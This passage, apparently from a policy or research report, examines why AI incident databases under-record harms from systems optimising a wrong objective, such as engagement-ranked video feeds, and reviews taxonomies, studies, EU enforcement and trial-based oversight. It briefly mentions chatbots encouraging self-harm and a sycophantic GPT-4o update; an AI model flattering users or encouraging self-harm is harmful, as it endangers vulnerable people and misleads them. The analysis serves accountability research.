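Companies could help at the disclosure stage by explaining what their systems optimise, but they seldom respond publicly to incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that editors had tagged official responses in only 48. There were few or no formal responses to many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system, as most big video platforms do with their ranking systems.

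Which incidents a database records depends on who reads the news. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, mostly by sending in articles they happened to come across. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It may treat articles about the same event as reports of separate events if they appear more than four days apart, so a slow harm that newspapers revisit every few months could become several entries.

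Biases at different filters multiply. Suppose that each of the six filters passes half of the harms that reach it, so that one harm in 64 enters the database. If detection and attribution each pass only one in 20 instead, and the other filters are unchanged, the figure falls to one in 6,400. These rates are invented, but they show how losses at the early filters can leave editors almost nothing to classify.

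### Coding the video feed

Annotators can label reports in the AI Incident Database under several taxonomies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that 214 of more than 750 incidents had labels from CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 had labels from the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. Any count based on these labels covers only part of the database.

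CSET's annotators answer many questions about each incident. The table gives plausible answers to five of these questions, based on the AI Incident Database's published field definitions.

| CSET question | The daughter's illness | Other users' lost evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Did tangible harm occur? | Yes | Probably not |
| Could someone identify the specific person harmed? | Yes | Arguable |
| Is there a direct and clear link to the technology? | Maybe | Maybe |
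| Did someone intend the AI to do the harm? | No | Arguable |
| How autonomous was the system? | Level 1 or 3 | Level 1 or 3 |

Tangible harm requires observable injury, loss or damage, so an illness counts but a regretted evening doesn't. CSET also covers some intangible harms, with questions about matters such as discrimination, access to public services and harmful content, but regretted evenings don't fit these well either. Paeth and colleagues add that it is inherently difficult to know whether an intangible harm definitely occurred or only might have.

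The question about identity doesn't require anyone to know who the harmed person is, as long as someone could in theory find out. The company's logs identify every user, but finding out which of them the ranking harmed would require knowing how each person's year would have gone without it. An annotator could instead record a class of people, such as "Twitter users", an example from CSET's guidance.

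Whether the harm counts as intended depends on how the annotator describes it. The company wanted long sessions but presumably did not want anyone to fall ill, so the harm was unintended if the annotator describes it as the illness. If the annotator instead describes it as people watching for too long, a critic could say that the company optimised for it.

On CSET's autonomy scale, a level 1 system operates independently without simultaneous human oversight, and a level 3 system gives information to a person who decides whether to act on it. An annotator who sees the feed as software that ranks and plays videos unsupervised would choose level 1, while one who sees it as a list of suggestions would choose level 3. The level chosen therefore depends on the annotator's position in the dispute about user choice.

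The GMF taxonomy records what a system was for, how it worked and what technical failure led to the harm. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", quote the report they relied on and give their reasons. For a video feed, they can mark the goal of recommending videos as known, but they may have to mark the method as potential unless the company has described its model.

The cause is harder to label. Even if the company has said publicly that it optimises minutes watched, that establishes the proxy but doesn't show that it made the daughter ill. An annotator who names the objective as the cause should therefore probably mark it as potential. Another might leave the field empty because nothing failed technically. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy focuses on technical failures while the database also contains harms without any, and they suggest that annotators need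 not apply the taxonomy to those cases. This sensibly protects the taxonomy, but it could exclude objective failures from a count of causes even when the database records the harm.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy classifies risks by entity (who or what caused the problem), intentionality (whether it was intentional) and timing (whether it arose before or after deployment). Three careful coders could each classify the daughter's illness differently.

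| What the coder treats as the cause | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chose minutes watched as the proxy | Human | Deliberate choice, unintended harm | Before deployment |
| The model found that some videos keep tired people watching | AI | Unintentional | After deployment, if it learned this from live users |
| The daughter kept watching | Human | Deliberate choice, unintended harm | After deployment |

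All three causes may pass the but-for test, because the daughter might have slept if the company had chosen another proxy, if the model had never found that strategy, or if she had closed the app. The coder therefore has to decide which of the three ought to have been different, and that is partly a judgement about responsibility. A researcher who counts only incidents caused by AI would include the second coder's entry and leave out the other two, although all three coders read the same complaint.

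Sidhu and colleagues accept that reasonable people may classify an incident differently, and they see some value in having several taxonomies because each answers a different question. Having several works well when one describes the harm and another the cause, but it doesn't help when coders using the same taxonomy disagree about the same field.

### The nearest counts of objective failures

Recent studies have counted the causes of AI incidents, but their main categories don't isolate a wrong or misaligned objective. The closest category is "integration harm", one of six mechanisms that *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) derives from more than 200 incidents. It covers systems that work as intended, without misuse or attack, but do harm as a side effect of where and how people deploy them. One example is a Starbucks scheduling system that matched shifts to predicted customer traffic,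 which saved the company money but gave workers unpredictable hours and incomes.

The Starbucks case looks like an objective failure if the intended objective included the workers' interests, but if the objective was only to cut costs, the system achieved it. The category also includes cases where the objective may have been fine. ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, led to about 70 police dispatches a day in Chicago, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911. The system could have detected gunfire perfectly and still had this effect.

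Some objective failures probably fall under another of Hoffmann's mechanisms, "AI failures", which includes errors, malfunctions and biased output. The health programme that ranked patients by cost predicted costs accurately, but its results were biased, so a coder could reasonably classify it as an AI failure. In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures. That count does not distinguish systems that had broken down from those that had accurately optimised the wrong objective.

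*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents involving people under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database and 141 from AIAAIC, another public archive. Two researchers coded the incidents and resolved disagreements by discussion. Each incident received only one failure mode, the mechanism closest to the reported harm.

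| Group of failure modes | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Human, organisational and deployment failures | 779 |
| Misuse | 297 |
| Technical failures of the model | 196 |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 |

The most common single mode was a violation of contextual norms, with 398 incidents, such as putting a chatbot that discusses adult topics into an app used by 13-year-olds. None of the modes described is a wrong objective. Addiction or compulsive use, the kind of harm that critics of the feed have in mind, was coded in 79 incidents. But that figure counts harms, and compulsive use can have causes other than the objective.

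The rule of one failure mode per incident makes objective failures especially easy to miss. Jiao and colleagues write that weak age checks, recommenders optimised for engagement, persuasive design and missing crisis procedures can jointly produce severe harm. A company usually chooses the objective long before any user is harmed, so another failure will often be closer to the harm. If a ten-year-old gets past a weak age check and the feed keeps her up all night, a coder might record only the company's failure to comply with rules on children's accounts. The researchers acknowledge that their counts show the closest failure rather than the whole chain.

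They also measured agreement between their coders on a random sample of 150 incidents, before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure modes as provisional. The coders agreed somewhat less about failure modes than about harms, even though they did not have to decide whether an objective was wrong.

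### Incidents and corporate disclosures

Companies' own disclosures might cover any objective failures that incident databases miss. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compared these disclosures with recorded incidents.

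They collected 9,001 incidents from the same three sources Jiao and colleagues used, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. Language models assigned each incident, and each relevant passage in the filings, to one of the 24 risk types in the MIT repository. On a test set of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (on a similar scale to Krippendorff's alpha).

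In half of the 1,901 cases, the company never disclosed the relevant type of risk. Companies disclosed it for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of "social system harms", which include damage to the information ecosystem and concentration of power. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents.

In one of the undisclosed cases, changes to Google's search ranking algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. The outlets could presumably see the loss because they had earlier traffic figures, much as ChatGPT users could compare a sycophantic update with the previous version. Neither of the filings the researchers compared from Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned this type of risk.

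The 2% figure depends partly on how finely incidents are classified. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to filings by seven broad domains instead of 24 types, the undisclosed share of social system harms fell from 98% to 58%. With the broad domains, a warning that a chatbot may give false answers also counts as a disclosure of harm to the information ecosystem. The narrower match seems more informative because these are different risks, but most social system harms are undisclosed even under the broad one.

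The researchers argue that companies tend to mention a harm in filings once it could cost them money. People who suffer discrimination can sue, whereas a harm spread across the public seldom gives anyone a legal claim. If that is right, filings are unlikely to reveal harms such as lost evenings. The study can't show how many objective failures the databases miss, because it starts from incidents they already contain. It also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

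### How strong the evidence of under-recording is

The clearest evidence that incident databases miss many cases concerns chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's published figures with data on chatbot use to estimate that, in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year. Six concerned individual people, and the others were safety tests and stories covering many cases.

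The estimate is rough, since it applies OpenAI's rates to every company's chatbots. A bad reply also doesn't always injure anyone, so the gap between 4 million and six overstates the number of missing injuries. But the database would look close to complete only if the estimate were many thousands of times too high. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the bad replies came from a wrong objective and how many from ordinary mistakes.

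The claim that incident databases under-count objective failures in particular rests mostly on argument. Jiao and colleagues reason that slowly accumulating harms, such as dependence, rarely produce an event that anyone can report, so their dataset probably under-counts them. Hoffmann similarly suspects that integration harm is under-represented because journalists prefer more spectacular cases. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study compares the databases with an independent count of objective failures. To produce such a count, researchers would have to decide, for a sample of systems, whether people would have been better off with a different objective, and that comparison is already missing.

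Incident databases don't necessarily miss these failures. Incident 348 in the AI Incident Database concerns an allegation that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear whether any individual viewer was directly harmed, but the editors included it as a possible harm to society. The objective may not have been at fault, but the entry shows that editors can accept a diffuse harm from a recommender without a breakdown or an injured person.

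A classification scheme can also group small harms. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. For psychological harm from chatbots, they found that nobody could answer the but-for question for a single interaction. Their criteria let them treat interactions with a shared root cause as a cluster, which qualified for escalation.

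This is encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own scheme on cases they had selected. They also report that when they used numerical descriptions of severity, the chatbot case did not reach the "severe" level in any category of harm. It scored one level lower in several categories, and the scheme had no way to add those scores together. Another of their ten cases is labelled "strategic misalignment by autonomous agent", but they chose the cases to cover different kinds of risk, so its inclusion is not evidence of how common misaligned objectives are.

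### The case for strict boundaries

Editors could include more objective failures by accepting general claims about a system's effects, but this would make the record harder to use. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, a language model counted two instances of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two composite entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. A trend plotted from these totals would mostly reflect how editors had grouped the reports.

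The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, three individual cases remained. Strict rules about what counts as one event make it easier to compare years and databases, and help people find similar cases when they are trying to prevent a new one.

Requiring a specific event is also arguably fairer to companies. An entry publicly links a named company to an alleged harm, and Richards and colleagues report that contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. When the standard of proof is that low, a specific event at least gives the company something it can check and answer. If a service qualified for an entry just by being imperfect, editors could list every recommender on the market.

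These are good reasons to require a specific event, but they don't justify recording only one cause or leaving the objective out. An annotator can label the objective as a potential cause without making a definite accusation against the company. It would also help to record the baseline, such as "compared with the previous ranking" or "compared with no feed", in the space the GMF taxonomy already provides for an annotator's reasons. Two annotators who disagreed about the feed could then see whether they disagreed about the facts or had used different baselines.

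## Reporting and oversight that do not require proof in each case

Editors of incident databases look for a specific event with a plausible cause, and people who lost evenings to the video feed can seldom offer either. Reports in medicine require less. If a patient has a heart attack while taking a drug, the patient, the doctor or the manufacturer can report it as an adverse event. The term covers any harm to someone using the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Analysts look for patterns across many reports, and researchers test the suspicious patterns in trials. The AI Act is stricter, because a provider's report depends on a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

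### Rare reactions and common illnesses

Reports that don't prove what caused an illness are most useful when the illness is rare. Suppose a liver disease normally affects one person in a million each year, and doctors report ten cases among 100,000 patients in a new drug's first year. Without the drug, we would expect 0.1 cases, so the ten stand out even if no doctor can prove what caused any of them.

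Suppose another drug raises the yearly rate of heart attacks from 10 per 1,000 patients to 15. A doctor with 20 patients on the drug would see a heart attack about every three years instead of every five, and would be very unlikely to notice the change. The total number of reports doesn't help much either, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and a news story about the drug could double the reports without any change in patients' health. If a trial randomly gave 10,000 patients the drug and 10,000 a placebo for a year, it would find about 150 heart attacks in the first group and 100 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 trials.

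The feed's harms are more like the heart attacks. A million reports of late nights would only confirm that people stay up late. Reports could still help investigators decide where to look, for example if users of one app complained far more often than users of a similar one, but measuring the feed's effect requires a control group.

Collecting reports from more kinds of people helps when they can recognise what happened. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine American industries and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. The aviation regulator alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the regulator's systems. Pilots generally know when a plane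 has hit an animal, but a user may not know that they lost an evening because of how a system ranked content.

### Measuring harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology to get more out of incomplete records. A raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report harm, how widely they use a system and how often each use does harm. Their method tries to separate these:

1. **Ask a precise question.** It names a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. For the feed, one might ask: "Among adults in Germany who open the feed after 10 pm, how many stay at least an hour longer than they intended, per month?"
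2. **Estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods.** Exposure is the opportunity for harm, such as the number of late-night sessions. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Failing that, analysts combine partial sources, and as a last resort they ask experts for a plausible range.
3. **Abstain if the evidence is too weak.** Analysts give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.
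4. **Compare the trends.** Analysts divide harm by exposure and see how the result changed between the periods.

The two trends together give four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Mengesha and colleagues used this method to estimate that there were 4 million harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025. The table also includes the exposure figures and figures for 2024.

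| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The trend counts as mitigating because the harmful share of conversations fell by almost half, although the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, which alone would suggest that chatbots were getting more dangerous. When the researchers allowed for errors of roughly a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they put the probability at 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

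The falling share is based on OpenAI's own tests, from which Mengesha and colleagues infer that ChatGPT's default model responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. If rival chatbots improved more slowly, the real fall was smaller. OpenAI also used deliberately challenging conversations, so the totals for both years may be too high.

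Even with perfect data, the method only compares one year with the year before, so it can't show how many harmful responses a chatbot trained on a different objective would have given. Suppose the feed keeps 40% of its late-night users an hour too long in both years, while its audience doubles. Because harm per exposure is steady while exposure rises, the basic version of the grid classifies the trend as mitigating, a category that Mengesha and colleagues associate with safeguards that work. The version that allows for uncertainty more sensibly treats a steady trend as unclassifiable. Neither version would flag a feed that has caused harm at the same rate since launch.

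The method also misses changes that reverse within a period, so annual figures could hide an episode like the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis must consider net harm, subtracting any harm AI prevents by displacing other causes. For the chatbots, that means estimating how the same people would have fared with a search engine, a friend or nobody to talk to.

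### Duties that apply to a platform's design

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can examine a service's design without waiting for an incident. Article 34 requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks their services create, including how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. Neither article requires anyone to identify a victim or prove that a feed made a particular person ill.

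The European Commission used these duties against TikTok and Meta three times in 2026 over the way their services hold users' attention.

| Date | Service | What the Commission criticised | What it wants from the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | Unspecified changes |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | The same kinds of feature | Less focus on engagement |
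| 6 November | TikTok | Repeated recommendations of similar, potentially harmful videos | More weight on what users say they want |

All three findings are preliminary, and the Commission appears not to have made a final decision on any of them as of early December 2026. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of that company's worldwide annual turnover.

In the February case, TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Meta, and adds that the company disregarded information about how optimising formats such as reels and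 stories could lead to excessive use. A company can check such indicators in its own logs without knowing how any user's year would otherwise have gone.

Of the three cases, the November case is the closest to a claim that the system optimises the wrong objective. EU officials called it their first direct challenge to the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's complaint that the system treats repeated viewing of potentially triggering videos as "positive signs of interest". Someone who keeps watching videos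 about sadness may be unwell rather than enjoying them, so the complaint is about using viewing as a proxy for interest. Investigators studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because they believed the harm came from repetition.

TikTok dismissed the February findings as "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). It called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). There is also outside criticism. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the Meta finding has a "contestable legal basis" and is easier to understand as a strategic and symbolic move.

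In the November investigation, officials studied TikTok's internal documents and data, analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and used secret test methods. This can be good evidence of how the feed behaves. But Martin mentions no trial comparing it with a feed based on stated preferences, and a teenager preoccupied with her weight might ask for the same videos the current feed shows her. The Commission may be able to show that TikTok assessed its risks badly without that comparison, but it needs the comparison to know whether its remedy would work.

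Risk assessments can also look thorough while measuring the wrong thing. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, which gives a single set of ratings to a broad category of "online engagement risks". TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard against rabbit holes spreads out similar videos that break no rules. But the evidence for the lower rating includes removals of videos that did break the rules, and those removals can't show whether users still get one sad video after another. Isola proposes judging the safeguard by how often and for how long users receive harmful sequences.

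The Commission has also proposed regulating the proxy directly. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A regulator could enforce this rule without estimating harm. But the word "solely" may leave a loophole, since a platform might add a second signal and give it almost no weight.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain data from very large platforms to study systemic risks and the measures against them. This could reduce the platforms' control over the evidence, especially if researchers can see the results of internal trials. But researchers can't obtain data that a platform never collected, such as answers to surveys it didn't run.

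### Permanent comparison groups

A regulator could fill part of this gap by requiring large platforms to keep a small random group of users on a feed that doesn't optimise engagement, as Twitter did with its chronological timeline. Each company would measure sleep, mood and satisfaction in both groups, so the comparison would already exist when somebody complained.

The group can be small if the harm is common. With about 1,500 people in each group, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sleep disorders from 40% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise in a rarer harm from 1 to 1.5 cases per 10,000 people would take about 780,000 in each. On a platform with 150 million users, a group of 1% would be large enough to detect either rise.

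A permanent group has some of the same weaknesses as shorter trials, including that everyone else's feed affects what its members see. It also allows comparison with only one alternative feed, which the company could quietly change unless it had to record every update.

TikTok has used a large comparison group, but reportedly to measure the proxy. According to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company withheld its algorithm's safeguard against repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of its US users, or about 15 million people, to measure engagement. One of them was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that he viewed more than 7,500 videos in the two weeks before his death, 73% of which had themes of sadness or personal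 struggles. Two US senators have accused the company of withholding the safeguard to find out whether protecting users would hurt its finances.

If TikTok had measured distress, the experiment could have shown whether the safeguard reduced it across millions of people, though not whether the safeguard would have saved this boy.

A lawsuit in New York also alleges that TikTok secretly ran "ghost" and "placebo" experiments on thousands of children and teenagers, according to The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026). Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026) describes safety tools that did not work, and notes that TikTok disputes the allegations. A dummy tool can help researchers separate a tool's effect from the effect of feeling protected. But patients in a drug trial normally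 know they might get a placebo, and can refuse to take part.

Doctors generally accept random assignment if experts are unsure which treatment is better, participants consent, and an independent board can stop the trial. By that standard, secretly withholding a safeguard from children is very hard to defend. A company could fairly reply that nobody knows whether a safeguard works until it is tested, and that any gradual rollout withholds it from some people. The reply is stronger now that the Commission says TikTok's techniques for varying the feed are ineffective. This argument justifies a short test of users' well-being, but not an open-ended test of engagement.

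Comparing two objectives is easier to defend, because both groups can keep every known safeguard, but the company would still be imposing a feed that some people like less. It could ask adults to volunteer for a random draw, although the results might then not apply to people who decline. The company should also end the comparison once the evidence is clear. If a ratings feed proves much better for users, the company has no good reason to keep the other 99% on the minutes feed.

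### Recording the objective before launch

Before releasing a system, a company could also record the system's purpose, the proxy it optimises, how the company will measure success at that purpose separately from the proxy, and which baseline it will use. Medical researchers register trials in advance for a similar reason, so that they can't choose a more flattering outcome after seeing the results. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models had some of this effect in April 2025, because they gave critics a standard the company had set for itself.

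The record has to be specific. Isola notes that TikTok doesn't say in its report how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". A more useful record would state, for example, that at least 70% of surveyed users should consider their last session worth their time, and that the company will review the ranking if the figure falls below 65%.

Companies might respond by describing their purposes narrowly, as they might under the AI Act. But the public would at least know what each company was trying to do, and a regulator could still apply a different standard.

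A published target can also become a new proxy for companies to optimise. If a company must keep its survey score above 65%, it has a reason to ask users the question just after a funny video. A regulator could guard against this by running its own surveys and varying the questions. The Commission similarly keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them.

### False alarms, workload and privacy

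Looking for harm without waiting for proof produces false alarms. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 combinations of system and harm, and in 20 of them the system is making people worse off. If the regulator's test detects 80% of these problems and flags 5% of the other 980 cases, the test will raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones. An alarm is therefore a good reason to start a trial or ask for documents, but not to impose a fine.

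Fines can also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems work both for learning from incidents and for holding companies accountable, because people are less willing to report problems to an organisation that might punish them. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary. Similarly, a company may stop running internal trials if it expects a regulator to use them against it, which is an argument for making some trials compulsory.

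Compulsory trials would be a heavy burden for small companies and would often be pointless. A platform with 100,000 users couldn't detect the rare harm in the earlier calculation even if it enrolled all of them. Requiring trials makes more sense for very large platforms, which already run experiments routinely.

Privacy is harder to protect. To learn whether a feed affects sleep or mood, someone has to ask users about both and link their answers to their viewing history, which may reveal an eating disorder or suicidal thoughts. A regulator can estimate the average effect from group totals, without individual records from the company, but totals can hide which people are worst affected. In the earlier example, the minutes feed did the most damage to people who already watched after midnight, and investigators could find this only by linking each person's diagnosis to their viewing history.
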